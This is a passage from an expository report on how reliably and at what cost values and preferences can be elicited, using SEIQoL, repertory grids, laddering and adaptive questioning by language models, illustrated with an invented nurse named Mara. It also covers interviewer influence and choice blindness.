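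Naming more areas won't correct the weight of one that is only temporarily prominent in a person's mind. The assistant can instead ask Mara to set the disc again as she expects it to look a year after her mother's treatment ends. If her mother's part shrinks from 30 to 10, the present disc is the better guide to this winter's shifts, and the later one is the better guide to a job she may keep for ten years. Laddering from the area also helps, as it did with her hours. As a similar precaution, O'Boyle and colleagues recommend that interviewers who return to the same person elicit a new set of areas each time, then have the person rate and weight the original set again.

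## Checking whether the result is reliable

If an interviewer asked Mara, the invented nurse, to name her five areas again, she might well give a different five. Her life may have changed since the last interview, or she may simply have had other things on her mind. An assistant should update her profile only if she has changed, so it needs some idea of how much her answers vary when she hasn't.

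### Why Cronbach's alpha doesn't fit

For a questionnaire like the PVQ-RR, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha. For k items, its formula is:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

An item's variance measures how much people's answers to it differ, which makes sense when everyone answers the same sentence. In SEIQoL, the first area might be "caring for my mother" for Mara and "golf" for someone else, so the variance mixes ratings of unrelated things. If some people had named their areas in a different order, alpha could change even though every area and its rating stayed the same.

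A high alpha isn't desirable here either. Mara's finances and her patients' recoveries are separate parts of her life, and one can go well while the other goes badly. Moons, Marquet and colleagues reject internal consistency for SEIQoL for this reason in *Validity, reliability and responsiveness of the "Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life"*. Yorke rejects it for grids because a person's constructs are too varied to split into comparable halves.

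Some researchers calculate alpha anyway. In *Development and validation of a novel personalized electronic patient-reported outcome measure*, people with cystic fibrosis described up to five areas of their own. Alpha was 0.83 for the 223 who described at least three, and 0.90 for the 62 who described five. By the formula, going from three items to five would by itself raise 0.83 to about 0.89. These values suggest that people who were doing well in one area tended to be doing well in the others, or that some people just give high ratings. They don't show that people would name the same areas again.

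Bell (1990), in *Repertory grids as mental tests*, notes that terms like reliability come from theories of standard tests, but finds it reasonable to expect accuracy from a technique that people use in important decisions about others' lives. For a profile in Mara's own words, that means checking whether the same values, weights and links appear when she is asked again, and whether two people reading her answers would record the same values.

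### Whether the same values return

Suppose Mara names 8 values today and 9 a month later, without looking at her first list, and 6 appear on both. She has then repeated 6/8, or 75%, of her original values. A longer second list can inflate this figure. If she named 40 values the second time, most of the original 8 would probably be among them. A stricter measure divides the number of shared values by the number of different values across both lists. Here that is 6/(8 + 9 − 6) = 6/11, or 0.55. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

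An overlap of 0.55 means little without a comparison, because different people also give many of the same answers. In *A comparative analysis of health-related and individual quality of life*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease, the most important areas were health, family, relationships and autonomy. Hamidou and colleagues' French cancer patients also usually named family. If both of Mara's lists include family and health, that shows very little about the method, since two strangers' lists probably would too.

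A researcher therefore has to compare Mara's first list with other people's lists as well. They should preferably be nurses, because "my patients" is a distinctive answer among the general public but not on a hospital ward. Suppose the overlap between Mara and other nurses averages 0.35. One can then ask how far her own overlap gets from 0.35 towards a perfect 1:

(0.55 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.3

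If the average overlap with other nurses were only 0.10, the same calculation would give about 0.5. Mara's answers are the same in both cases, but the lower baseline makes them much better evidence that the method found something personal to her.

The early evidence on whether a person's constructs recur lacks a comparison with other people's constructs. Kelly quoted preliminary work in which Hunt had students produce constructs from two different but balanced lists of roles, such as a friend or a teacher. About 70% of the constructs were common to both lists. In 1961, Fjeld and Landfield had students repeat the procedure after two weeks and found correlations of about 0.80, even when the students chose different people for the roles. Both results are encouraging, particularly since the people being compared had changed. But two students who had never met might also have shared constructs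 such as "friendly" against "unfriendly", and we can't tell from these figures how many.

Yorke makes a different objection, that a list can be consistent and still leave out something important. He collected 27 grids from 14 first-year science teachers. Keeping control of a class is a common worry in that year, and it could decide whether they passed probation. Only two of the grids included a construct about control, although he had mildly prompted the teachers to think about it. One was from a teacher who could hear a noisy class next door. At the end of the year, in a quiet room, the same teacher didn't mention control, though he had just taken a pupil to the deputy head for punishment and later said he had serious discipline problems. Most of the teachers left control out of all their grids, which a retest would have counted as agreement.

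### Whether two readers find the same values

Counting 6 shared values assumes that someone can tell when two answers mean the same thing. Mara might say "see how people turn out" the first time and "follow patients through" the second. One coder would count these as one value, while another might count two, because the first is about finding out what happens to people and the second is about staying with them.

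With 8 answers on one list and 9 on the other, there are 72 possible pairs. Suppose one coder finds 6 matches and the other finds 7, with 5 in common. They agree about those 5 and about the 64 pairs that neither of them matched, which makes 69 out of 72, or 96%. This sounds excellent, but most of the pairs are obviously unrelated, and anyone would agree about them. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance, given how many matches each coder made:

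κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.9583 − 0.8356) ÷ (1 − 0.8356) ≈ 0.75

Even with a kappa of 0.75, which many researchers would accept, the result can differ a lot. Having 7 matches instead of 6 raises Mara's overlap from 0.55 to 0.70 (7/10).

Moons and colleagues consider agreement between raters irrelevant to SEIQoL because patients report on themselves. This is true of the ratings and weights, but the researchers also sorted patients' answers into groups such as family and health, and others might have sorted them differently. An assistant can avoid part of the problem by asking Mara whether the two phrases mean the same to her. A researcher comparing hundreds of lists can't easily ask everyone, and so needs at least two coders who don't know which lists belong to the same person.

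### Whether the weights return

The simplest measure for weights is the average change in points, taken only over values that appear both times. If one of Mara's areas drops out, the others grow to fill the disc, so a researcher should rescale the shared areas to add up to 100 before comparing them.

Here are two ways a retest of Mara's weights might turn out:

| | Mother | Patients | Own time | New nurses | Finances | Average change | Clinic's lead over ward |
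|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interview | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | | 10 points |
| Retest A | 25 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 4 points | 15 points |
| Retest B | 25 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 4 points | 0 points |

The weights move by the same average amount in both retests. Retest A strengthens the case for the clinic, while retest B leaves the two jobs exactly tied because it puts 10 more points on the area where they differ most. Correlations with the first set of weights (0.80 for A and 0.65 for B) partly reflect this difference but don't show how much it matters. An assistant should therefore measure how far the weights moved and also compare the jobs again using the new weights.

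Browne and colleagues found that the disc weights changed less between the two sessions than the weights from judgement analysis did. But the sessions were only 7 to 10 days apart, so some people may have remembered roughly how they had set the disc.

A person's weights could also come out the same twice because they confused weights with ratings both times. Among the patients Moons and colleagues studied, ratings and weights correlated at only 0.26, so most people seem to have distinguished the two. But the researchers had to exclude 50 of their 629 patients, some because they hadn't understood the procedure and others because a companion had answered for them.

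### Whether the links return

A researcher tests the links between constructs in a grid by having the person rate the same elements on the same constructs again. The researcher then calculates a correlation or distance for every pair of constructs in each grid and checks how closely the two sets of figures agree. Mara's three constructs would give only three pairs, far too few for this check.

Smith (2000), in *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, interviewed 20 primary school teachers three times, about six months apart. The pattern of relationships between each teacher's constructs had an average agreement of 0.77 over the 12 months. This is the most relevant grid result for an assistant because it concerns individual people, a limited subject and a realistic length of time. However, the calculation requires using the same constructs both times,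 so it can't show whether the teachers would have come up with the same constructs again.

Smith also tested two summary scores for each grid over the year. Intensity, which measures how strongly a person's constructs are related overall, had a retest correlation of 0.87, and the share of variance on the first principal component had one of 0.73. Among 82 Spanish and American participants who completed grids on four occasions, most such scores had retest correlations of around 0.85 for periods of up to a month. These scores describe how closely a person's constructs are related, which seems fairly stable, but Mara could keep the same score while replacing every one of her constructs.

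The older studies in Yorke's review give lower figures, with a median of about 0.60 across many different measures. Part of the reason is what people had to rate. In one experiment by Bannister and Mair, the average consistency over six weeks was 0.93 when people ranked common objects on physical qualities. In another, where they ranked 15 photographs of people on personal qualities, it was 0.56. Mara knows her own ward well, but her ratings of a community clinic may change between sessions if she has never worked at one. She should also rate the same jobs each time, since Bell, Vince and Costigan (2002), in *Which vary more in repertory grid data*, found that elements often account for more of the variation in a grid than constructs do.

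Group averages can make grids look far more reliable than they are for any one person. Researchers have often quoted a figure of 0.95 from a study by Sperlinger, in which people rated themselves and eleven others, then did so again about eight months later with new constructs. Yorke explains that this figure comes from comparing average distances between the self and the others across the whole group. People tend to see themselves as similar to those they like and different from those they find difficult, so the averages would be similar the second time even if individuals' answers changed a lot. When Sperlinger compared each person's two grids, the correlation averaged 0.57, but for four of the 18 people it was between −0.06 and 0.18, which would have given an assistant almost nothing stable to rely on.

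A low figure can also come from a rating mistake. One teacher in Yorke's research seems to have reversed a single rating scale the second time, giving 5s where 1s belonged. The consistency of the pattern was 0.50 with that construct included and 0.96 without it. If one of Mara's constructs suddenly changes direction, her assistant should ask whether she mixed up the ends of the scale before concluding that she has changed her mind.

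Ladders need a looser comparison. Mara's ladder from "my hours are mine" had six links. Suppose that next month she gives the same reasons but goes straight from taking her mother to treatment to "you don't leave people halfway", without mentioning strangers. One new link replaces two old ones, so she now has five links, four of them shared with the first ladder. The overlap is only 4 of 7 distinct links, or 0.57, though her reasoning hasn't changed. A fairer test is whether each starting point still leads to the same values, directly or through other steps, and both branches of her ladder pass it.

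### Telling change from error

Kelly would have objected to treating all of this disagreement as a fault. According to Yorke, he saw a person as "a form of motion", so one shouldn't expect two grids to be nearly identical. Bannister and Mair argued that a good instrument should be stable when there is reason to expect stability and change when there is reason to expect change. This seems right, since a profile that gave Mara's mother the same weight during chemotherapy and a year after it ended might be insensitive rather than reliable. But people can also use this objection to defend a bad method, by calling any disagreement growth.

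Retesting after a short interval helps to distinguish error from real change. Gathercole and colleagues, whose study Yorke reviews, had 53 people complete three grids in a single session. Consistency on the retest had a median of 0.72 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.91. People's views of their acquaintances rarely change much within an hour or two, so the low scores must be mostly error. The median is also lower than the 0.77 that Smith found over a year. The two studies used different people and different grids, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between two grids comes from the procedure.

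If the interval is short, people may remember their earlier answers, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. The interview may also change how they think, as several of Yorke's teachers said it had. The 82 participants who completed grids four times gave gradually tighter ones. About two weeks is a sensible compromise for Mara, provided nothing important happens to her in between.

Researchers can use longer intervals to test whether a method responds to events, but only if they look at individual scores. Moons and colleagues repeated SEIQoL after about a year with 98 heart patients whose health and circumstances hadn't changed, and found no significant difference in the average index. But the average would also have stayed the same if half the patients had risen 20 points and half had fallen 20. Another 22 patients, who had developed complications such as an irregular heartbeat,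 rated their health lower than before, yet their average index rose from 74.1 to 80.8.

That rise could be error, or these patients may have come to judge their lives differently after falling ill. Researchers call such a change in a person's standards or priorities a response shift. In *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes*, a study of people without natural teeth, the researchers assumed that anyone who named different areas after three months had changed their idea of a good life. That assumption is too strong, because a patient who forgot to mention family the second time would also have been counted as having changed.

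With only two interviews, nobody can separate the two explanations statistically. A correlation of 0.72 could come from a perfect measure of people who changed or from a poor measure of people who didn't. In 1969, Heise proposed adding a third interview, and R Documentation's *heise* describes a ready-made function for the calculation. Suppose that a score correlates at 0.72 between the first and second interviews, 0.72 between the second and third, and 0.65 between the first and third. Error lowers all three correlations by the same factor, but real change has longer to build up between the first and third. The two can therefore be estimated as follows:

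- reliability = (0.72 × 0.72) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.80
- stability from one interview to the next = 0.65 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 0.90

*Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* (Valera) applies this approach to a knowledge test that 74 adults took once before a family planning course and twice afterwards. The approach fits because the course should change what people know, so their scores may change even if the test measures knowledge well.

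The method assumes that each change starts from where the person was at the previous interview, with no tendency to return to an earlier state. Mara would break this assumption if the weight she gives her mother rose during the treatment and then returned to its old level. When many people do this, answers from the first and third interviews agree more than the formula predicts, and it counts the temporary change as error. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor departures from the assumption can bias the result badly, and that the estimates are very imprecise when people change a lot.

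These correlations also describe a group, so an assistant can't use them to estimate the error in Mara's own answers. A simpler check is to compare how much her answers change at different times. If the weight for her mother moves by 3 points over two weeks and by 20 points after the treatment ends, the larger change is probably real. The assistant can then show her both discs and ask what happened.

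### What the evidence covers

The table sets out the retest and coder evidence for each method. A dash means that no figure turned up, not that none exists.

| Method | Same values return | Same weights return | Same links return | Coders agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-RR | Fixed by the list | Correlations of 0.30 to 0.56 for single values over three years, in adolescents | Links not measured for individuals | No coding needed |
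| Repertory grid | About 70% with different people to compare; correlations near 0.80 after two weeks | No weights in an ordinary grid | 0.77 over a year (Smith); median of about 0.60 across mixed measures (Yorke) | — |
| Laddering | — | No weights | — | — |
| SEIQoL with disc | — | Steadier than judgement analysis over 7–10 days (Browne and colleagues) | Links not recorded | — |
| Personal strivings | — | — | — | — |

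## How much time and effort each method takes

Retesting Mara, the invented nurse, doubles the time and effort she spends. She would hardly notice repeating a ten-question survey, but a second hour of laddering is a lot to ask.

### Answers and minutes

The times marked "est." in the table are rough estimates. They assume 6 seconds for a rating, 90 seconds for a comparison of three elements and 30 seconds for a written answer. The other times come from published accounts.

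| Method | Answers from the person | Minutes | Skill the interviewer needs | Likely discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-item value survey | 10 | 1 (est.) | No interviewer | Very little |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 6 (est.) | No interviewer | Some boredom |
| SEIQoL with disc | 15 | 5 to 50 | Explaining the tasks and checking what each area means | Depends on the areas named |
| Hard laddering on paper | Up to 39 | 20 (est.) | No interviewer | Mild, since people can leave spaces blank |
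| Grid with 12 elements and 10 constructs | 150 | 27 (est.) | Choosing elements and noticing empty opposites | Boredom during the ratings |
| Soft laddering | Varies | 60 to 75 | Considerable | Can become very personal |

Short surveys save time but lose precision. Rahman and colleagues used the Short Schwartz Value Survey, which has one item for each of the ten original values, and split the PVQ-RR into blocks to fit several measurements into one session. If an assistant kept only one of the PVQ-RR's three portraits for each value, the standard formula predicts that reliability would fall from 0.70 to 0.70 ÷ (3 − 2 × 0.70), or about 0.44.

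The number of ratings in a grid is the number of elements times the number of constructs. Eliciting 10 constructs takes 30 answers from Mara, since each needs a similarity, an opposite and a preferred end. Rating 12 elements on those constructs takes another 120 answers. New information starts to level off at 15 to 20 of each, which would require between 225 and 400 ratings.

Reynolds and Gutman say laddering typically takes 60 to 75 minutes, from the first distinctions to the finished ladders. People can usually name only 10 to 12 distinctions between products, and the interviewer chooses which to pursue, either by judgement or by asking which matter most. If the interview yields two or three ladders, each takes 20 to 38 minutes. Other researchers get many more ladders per interview. For example, Torres, Riba and Freeman (2015), in *Influence of personal values and the adoption of analytical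 tools*, built 84 ladders from ten interviews, though they listened to every recording six times to sort the answers.

For laddering, CGIAR RTB's *User guide to means-end chain analysis* allows the interviewer only two questions, which option the person prefers and why that is important. It still warns that the method takes skill and practice, presumably because it is hard to decide which answer to pursue and when to move on.

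A review found that average SEIQoL interview times ranged from 5 to 50 minutes across studies. In a study by Wettergren and colleagues, 40 cancer patients completed the SEIQoL on a touchscreen in a median of 5 minutes, and the slowest took 12.

The time a method takes is an imperfect measure of the effort it requires. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people watched videos of an assistive robot and said how they wanted it to behave. They took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds to complete a questionnaire and 6 minutes 16 seconds to give feedback in their own words, but found the second less mentally demanding. The comparison is fragile because leaving out one participant changed which method looked better on effort and frustration. Even so, talking freely for two extra minutes may well be easier than fitting one's views to someone else's questions. An assistant can also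 infer values from ordinary chat without asking extra questions, though participants in *AI and My Values* (2026) chatted for 3.3 hours on average to provide the material.

### The SEIQoL interview against a paper form

One way to save the interviewer's time is to give people a form instead. Burckhardt, Fleischer and Berg (2020), in *Agreement between the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life*, compared a paper form with the disc interview in 104 patients at a German heart surgery hospital. Half were randomly assigned to do the interview first, and the other half did the form first. The two sessions were about a day apart, and the same nurse attended both. Ninety-nine patients finished.

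The interview and paper versions produced similar areas. Physical health, family and partnership were the most common answers in both, although nine patients named religion in the interview and only one on paper; for travel, the numbers were three and 16. The counts compare groups of patients, and the study can't show whether one patient would have named the same areas both times, because the nurses copied each patient's areas from the first session into the second so that the scores would refer to the same things.

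Patients' interview and paper scores agreed poorly. The average index was almost identical, at 70.0 in the group interviewed first and 70.3 in the group that started on paper, but the 95% limits of agreement for individual patients ran from −31 to +36 points. Burckhardt and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of more than 10 points would be unacceptable. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely each person's two scores match, was 0.49.

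The paper form also produced more even weights. Physical health averaged 25.7 in the interview and 21.6 on paper, while finances averaged 12.2 in the interview and 17.9 on paper. Each area would get 20 if all five mattered equally. Burckhardt and colleagues suspect the layout caused this, because the form replaced the disc with five separate scales, so a patient could mark every area as very important. If they are right, the missing interviewer had little to do with it, and a disc on a screen might avoid the problem.

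The effect on advice could be large. Suppose Mara marked her five areas 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75 on separate scales. Converted to shares of 100, her weights would be about 22, 21, 20, 19 and 18 instead of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10. The order would stay the same, but the clinic's lead over the ward would shrink from 10 points to about 4.

What the form clearly lacked was someone to ask what an answer meant. Patients who named sports rated that area at 61 on paper and 27 in the interview, only days after heart surgery. Some of them had meant watching sports on television. The nurses discovered this because they queried ratings that looked too high for someone who could barely walk. (Querying only the high ratings could itself have pushed the average down.)

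All five patients who dropped out had started with the paper form. This may be chance, since all five would be in the same group about 6% of the time even if the order made no difference to dropout.

### Fatigue and too many whys

Long interviews can reduce the quality of answers as well as the number of people who finish. QRCA Views' *Dolphins, Volcanoes and Insights* (2025), written for professional interviewers, warns that people become less accurate as an interview goes on because they are tired, frustrated, unsure or unwilling to share more. This warning comes from practical experience, not measurement, but it is a problem for grids because Yorke found that a teacher's most important construct often appeared in the last third of the interview, when fatigue would be setting in. Two short sessions are probably better than one long one.

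Laddering also gets more personal with each "why". In its glossary, the Association for Qualitative Research calls the technique potentially "very intrusive and stressful". According to Reynolds and Gutman, people react to questions that are too personal by rephrasing their previous answer, saying they don't know, going silent, arguing about something irrelevant or criticizing the interview. The interviewer usually makes a note and comes back to the subject later.

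JDR Computers' *Advanced*, the background notes to a laddering program, sets a stricter limit. The program stops after two levels because, unlike a human interviewer, it can't notice that someone is uncomfortable. For Mara, two levels would lead from "my hours are mine" to taking her mother to treatment. Stopping there would protect her but miss the value behind it, "you don't leave people halfway". Most of the signs of discomfort that Reynolds and Gutman list are things people say, so a language model could be told to look for them. It would be safer still to tell Mara at the start that she can skip any question, and to get her permission before asking more about her mother's illness.

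### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to end the interview when new questions stop producing new values, but it is harder to decide how many unproductive questions to allow first. If every further question still had a 30% chance of bringing up something new, three in a row would produce nothing 34% of the time (0.7³) and six in a row 12% of the time, so stopping after three would often be too early. People can also run out of answers to one kind of question while having plenty left to say. Before stopping, the assistant should try another kind of prompt, such as the warning about missing objectives that Bond and colleagues tested.

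The assistant can also ask fewer questions by covering only the values that bear on a pending decision. Mara's two offers differ far more for the new nurses than for her mother. Before the other weights adjust, an extra point of weight on the new nurses changes the comparison by 0.7 points, while an extra point on her mother changes it by 0.1. A second question about the new nurses is therefore much more useful than a second one about her mother. But if the assistant decides too early which values are relevant, it could miss one that would change its advice. The profile might also be of little use for Mara's next decision.

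*When to Ask a Question* (2026) describes how many questions an assistant should ask as a trade-off. The user's preferences have n parts, and the assistant asks about k of them and guesses the rest. The best k balances the user's gain from a result that fits their preferences against the loss from each question. The model treats whatever the user reveals as correct, which is reasonable for a preferred colour but doubtful for a value that someone is putting into words for the first time.

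### Choosing the most informative question

An assistant can also choose the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, use this formula:

expected gain = present uncertainty − average uncertainty after the answer

The average counts each possible answer in proportion to its probability. With two possibilities, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is:

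H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 bit when the two are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain.

Suppose the assistant thinks Mara wants to see how her patients turn out for one of two reasons, either to check her own judgement or to stay with people until they are well. It considers the two equally likely, so it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. It can choose from three questions, and the probabilities in the table are its guesses.

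| Question | Chance of "yes" if she wants to check her judgement | Chance of "yes" if she wants to stay with people | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you care about your patients? | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| Do you keep in touch with nurses you trained? | 40% | 70% | 0.07 bits |
| Would regular reports on former patients be enough? | 90% | 20% | 0.40 bits |

For the question about reports, the overall chance of a "yes" is 55%. A "yes" would raise the probability that she wants to check her judgement from 50% to 82%, leaving 0.68 bits of uncertainty. A "no" would lower it to 11%, leaving 0.50 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.60 bits, down from 1 bit, so the expected gain is 0.40 bits. The question about caring is useless here, though it sounds the most relevant to her values, because she would almost certainly say yes whether or not she wants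 to check her judgement.

The calculation depends on the person's real reason being among the possibilities the assistant considers. If Mara's real reason is that she misses being thanked, a question designed to separate the other two reasons may never reveal it. Choosing questions this way therefore has the same main weakness as a fixed taxonomy, unless the assistant also asks some open questions.

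### Language models that choose their own questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a language model writes each question after reading the answers so far, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They recruited 388 people for experiments on recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses are valid. GPT-4 asked some groups open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and invented examples for others to judge. The remaining groups wrote a description of their preferences or, for articles only, labelled existing examples. Each interview lasted five minutes. The model then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

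Li and colleagues measured both speed and accuracy by calculating, after every minute, how much more probability the model gave to the person's actual answers. The interviews beat written descriptions in 7 of 10 comparisons. The yes-or-no questions beat them in all three subjects, although the result for stealing bread could have been chance. On a scale from 1 to 7, people generally rated the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description. The interviews did better partly because people describe their own preferences badly. For example, one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

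In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with 400 people designing a social media feed. Everyone first wrote a description of the feed they wanted. Half then had an interview with a language model, and the rest wrote a second description with instructions covering the same topics. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview and 29% preferred their first one. Of those who wrote a second description, 33% preferred the feed from it and 28% preferred their first one, so the interaction seems to have helped. The interview caused no significant extra mental burden or frustration, but some people found the resulting feed repetitive because they had specified too much.

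In these interviews, the model chooses what to ask without calculating anything. Bose and colleagues' system calculates the expected gain from each question, using patterns learned from other users. After five questions, its responses achieved 77% to 87% of the improvement possible with full knowledge of the user's preferences, not much more than the 72% to 82% achieved by the simplest alternative, which asked nothing and assumed average preferences. Choosing questions adaptively instead of at random saved about one question. The users were simulated, and the preferences concerned matters such as humour or formal definitions in an answer.

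The savings look much larger for survey questions about values. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks the question that should best predict a person's other answers. It stops when the expected improvement from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the expected improvement from the first. On existing World Values Survey answers from Britain and the United States, the system stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 questions and achieved 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy available from a full set of answers. The standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single dimension, achieved 31% with its usual stopping rule and 42% with the best one. On a second survey, with 33 questions to choose from, the new system achieved only 62.5%, about the same as the standard test.

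Eight questions can replace 131 because people's answers tend to be correlated. Someone's view of religion, for instance, helps predict their views on traditional morality. A system that relies on such patterns will be least accurate about whatever makes a person unusual, and Xu and colleagues suggest asking more questions of people whose answers don't fit the patterns. Nobody answered the shortened survey live, so the result doesn't show how people would experience it. People did answer adaptive questions in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026). The workload was not significantly different from writing a single prompt, but some participants found the sequence long and wanted to skip questions or go back.

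Even two questions can have a hidden cost. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. They were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the recommendation and more often accepted it unchanged, including when it broke a requirement stated in the task. They missed such errors more often in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. (Their recommendations also fitted their preferences better, so the questions alone may not explain the difference.)

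Mara could make the same mistake. If her assistant asks whether she prefers early or late shifts and then suggests early ones, she may not notice that the rota includes Tuesday afternoons. The assistant should list her firm requirements next to its recommendation and mark whether each job meets them. Checking the list would take her a few seconds.

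## How a human interviewer changes the answers

Some researchers choose repertory grids partly because they believe an interviewer can't influence the result. In *An exploration of the professional identity of clinical academics using repertory grid technique*, Burke, Misstear and Hennessy (2022) write that the method "essentially eliminates interviewer bias". They used it to find out what ten doctors who combine patient care with research think makes someone good at that work.

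The design limited the interviewer's influence. Each doctor thought of six to eight colleagues and called them A to H, so the interviewer never learned who they were. Software chose the triads at random, and the doctors supplied most of the constructs. But the interviewer still made many decisions. The table shows how similar decisions could change the grid of Mara, the invented nurse.

| Step | What happened in Burke and colleagues' study | What could happen to Mara's grid |
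|---|---|---|
| Elements | The interviewer asked for colleagues ranging from excellent to less effective, and added an ideal | If nobody suggests teaching as an element, she may not think of the new nurses |
| Question | Each comparison was "with respect to successful clinical academic practice" | Asked about "a good nursing job", she may leave out her mother |
| Probes | The interviewer explored each construct until it was clear and relevant | An interviewer who thinks free afternoons are a minor perk may not ask about them |
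| Wording recorded | Each end of a construct became a short label | "Checked on" may turn into "supervised", which sounds less unpleasant |
| Supplied constructs | The interviewer offered five at the end, which the doctors could accept, amend or discard | She may accept "good prospects" because it seems odd to refuse |
| Stopping point | The interview continued until the doctor had no more constructs | An interviewer in a hurry may take her first long silence as the end |

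The five supplied constructs included effective teaching, strong collaboration and public outreach. Versions of all three appear among the study's 20 final themes, and teaching and collaboration are among the six it ranks as most important. The doctors may well have thought of them anyway, but we can't tell from the themes how many would have. Two researchers independently sorted the constructs into themes and agreed on 90% of them, which is good evidence that the sorting was consistent. But the study can't show whether a different interviewer would have heard the same constructs, because one person conducted all ten interviews.

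Yorke points out that the more a researcher talks with someone about a grid, the better the researcher understands the answers, but also the more chances there are to influence them. He adds that both people want to finish, so the person may start answering carelessly, and the interviewer may lead them to constructs they wouldn't have produced. A strict script would prevent some of this, but it would also have stopped the German nurses from discovering that "sports" could mean watching television.

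### Answering to look good

People also adjust their answers to whoever is asking. Socially desirable answering means giving the answer that makes a good impression instead of the accurate one. Yorke cites a 1972 study by Lipschitz in which people revealed less private information when an unfamiliar man replaced a woman they knew. (Familiarity and sex changed together, so either could explain the result.)

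In Yorke's own interviews, his apparent role might have affected the answers. Two of his 14 science teachers at first took him for something like a school inspector, which would have given them a good reason not to mention trouble controlling a class. After the first grid and a feedback session, none of the teachers still saw him that way, but most left class control out of their later grids too, so fear of inspection can't be the whole explanation.

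Mara might likewise rank her patients above her free afternoons if she thought a future employer would see the answers. An interviewer can reduce this risk by telling her who will see them. Some of Yorke's teachers, trusting his promise of confidentiality, were frank to the point of indiscretion about their colleagues.

He also cites a 1973 review by Cozby in which people seemed to reveal more when interviewers encouraged them or shared something personal. But what people reveal isn't necessarily more accurate as a result. If an interviewer has just described nursing a sick parent, Mara has an extra reason to talk about her mother.

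### Encouraging some answers more than others

An interviewer can influence someone without suggesting an answer. In a 1955 experiment, Joel Greenspoon had students say whatever words came to mind. When he murmured "mm-hmm" after plural nouns, they said more of them. Eelen, Depreeuw and Van Den Bergh (2018), in *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus*, explain that psychologists soon used such experiments to argue that even the least directive therapists were steering their clients.

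Carl Rogers was the obvious person to test because he founded client-centred therapy and held that a therapist should accept clients unconditionally. In 1966, Charles Truax analysed recordings of one long, successful course of therapy that Rogers had conducted, comparing how much empathy, warmth and direction Rogers showed after different kinds of client statement. Rogers responded differently to some kinds, such as statements that showed insight, and most of the kinds he favoured became more common as the therapy went on.

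This was only one client, and someone who is recovering may show more insight whatever the therapist does. Eelen and colleagues find the early experiments somewhat naive, because they treated a murmur as a reward without considering who was giving it to whom. Clients also influence therapists. More recent evidence suggests a real but modest effect. In an analysis of 1,573 therapy sessions, *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (2026) found that therapists' empathy and exploration had small but consistent associations with what clients disclosed in their next turn. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that the empathy caused the disclosure.

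Even a small effect could build up over an hour. Suppose Mara's interviewer says "that's lovely" whenever she mentions patients and "okay" whenever she mentions her hours. By the end, she may have said far more about patients, and a reader of the transcript could easily conclude that they matter most to her. An assistant shouldn't calculate weights from how much someone said about each topic, at least without checking how much the interviewer encouraged each one.

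### Accepting a false record of one's own view

Interviewers often summarize an answer and ask whether they have it right. The person may say yes even when the summary is wrong. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with 160 people they met in a park. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. One group judged general principles, and the other judged issues in the news. The experimenter then asked them to turn back to the first page, read three of the statements aloud and explain their ratings.

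Two of the three statements now had the opposite meaning, because the slip of paper with the originals had stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now had the same rating next to a statement that it should be permitted to. The experimenter summed up the new position in a question, such as "so you do agree that…?", and waited for the participant to explain it. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for a failure to notice such a switch.

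Participants corrected, or later claimed to have noticed, 47% of the reversed statements. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Many of these opinions were fairly strong. The accepted reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points, and people missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals.

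This is an unusually hard test, because the false record had the participants' own marks on it. Mara might find it easier to contradict an interviewer's paraphrase. People may also be more likely to correct a record when a mistake seems plausible. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), people corrected only 12% of false answers in an experiment that used a similar magic trick, but 41% in a second experiment. One possible explanation given in the study is that people find it easier to believe in a computer error than in a paper survey that rewrites itself. However, the two experiments also differed in other ways.

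Accepting a false answer doesn't always change what someone does later. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, unlike earlier results from Sweden. Participants were less confident about the switched answers, even when they hadn't noticed the switch.

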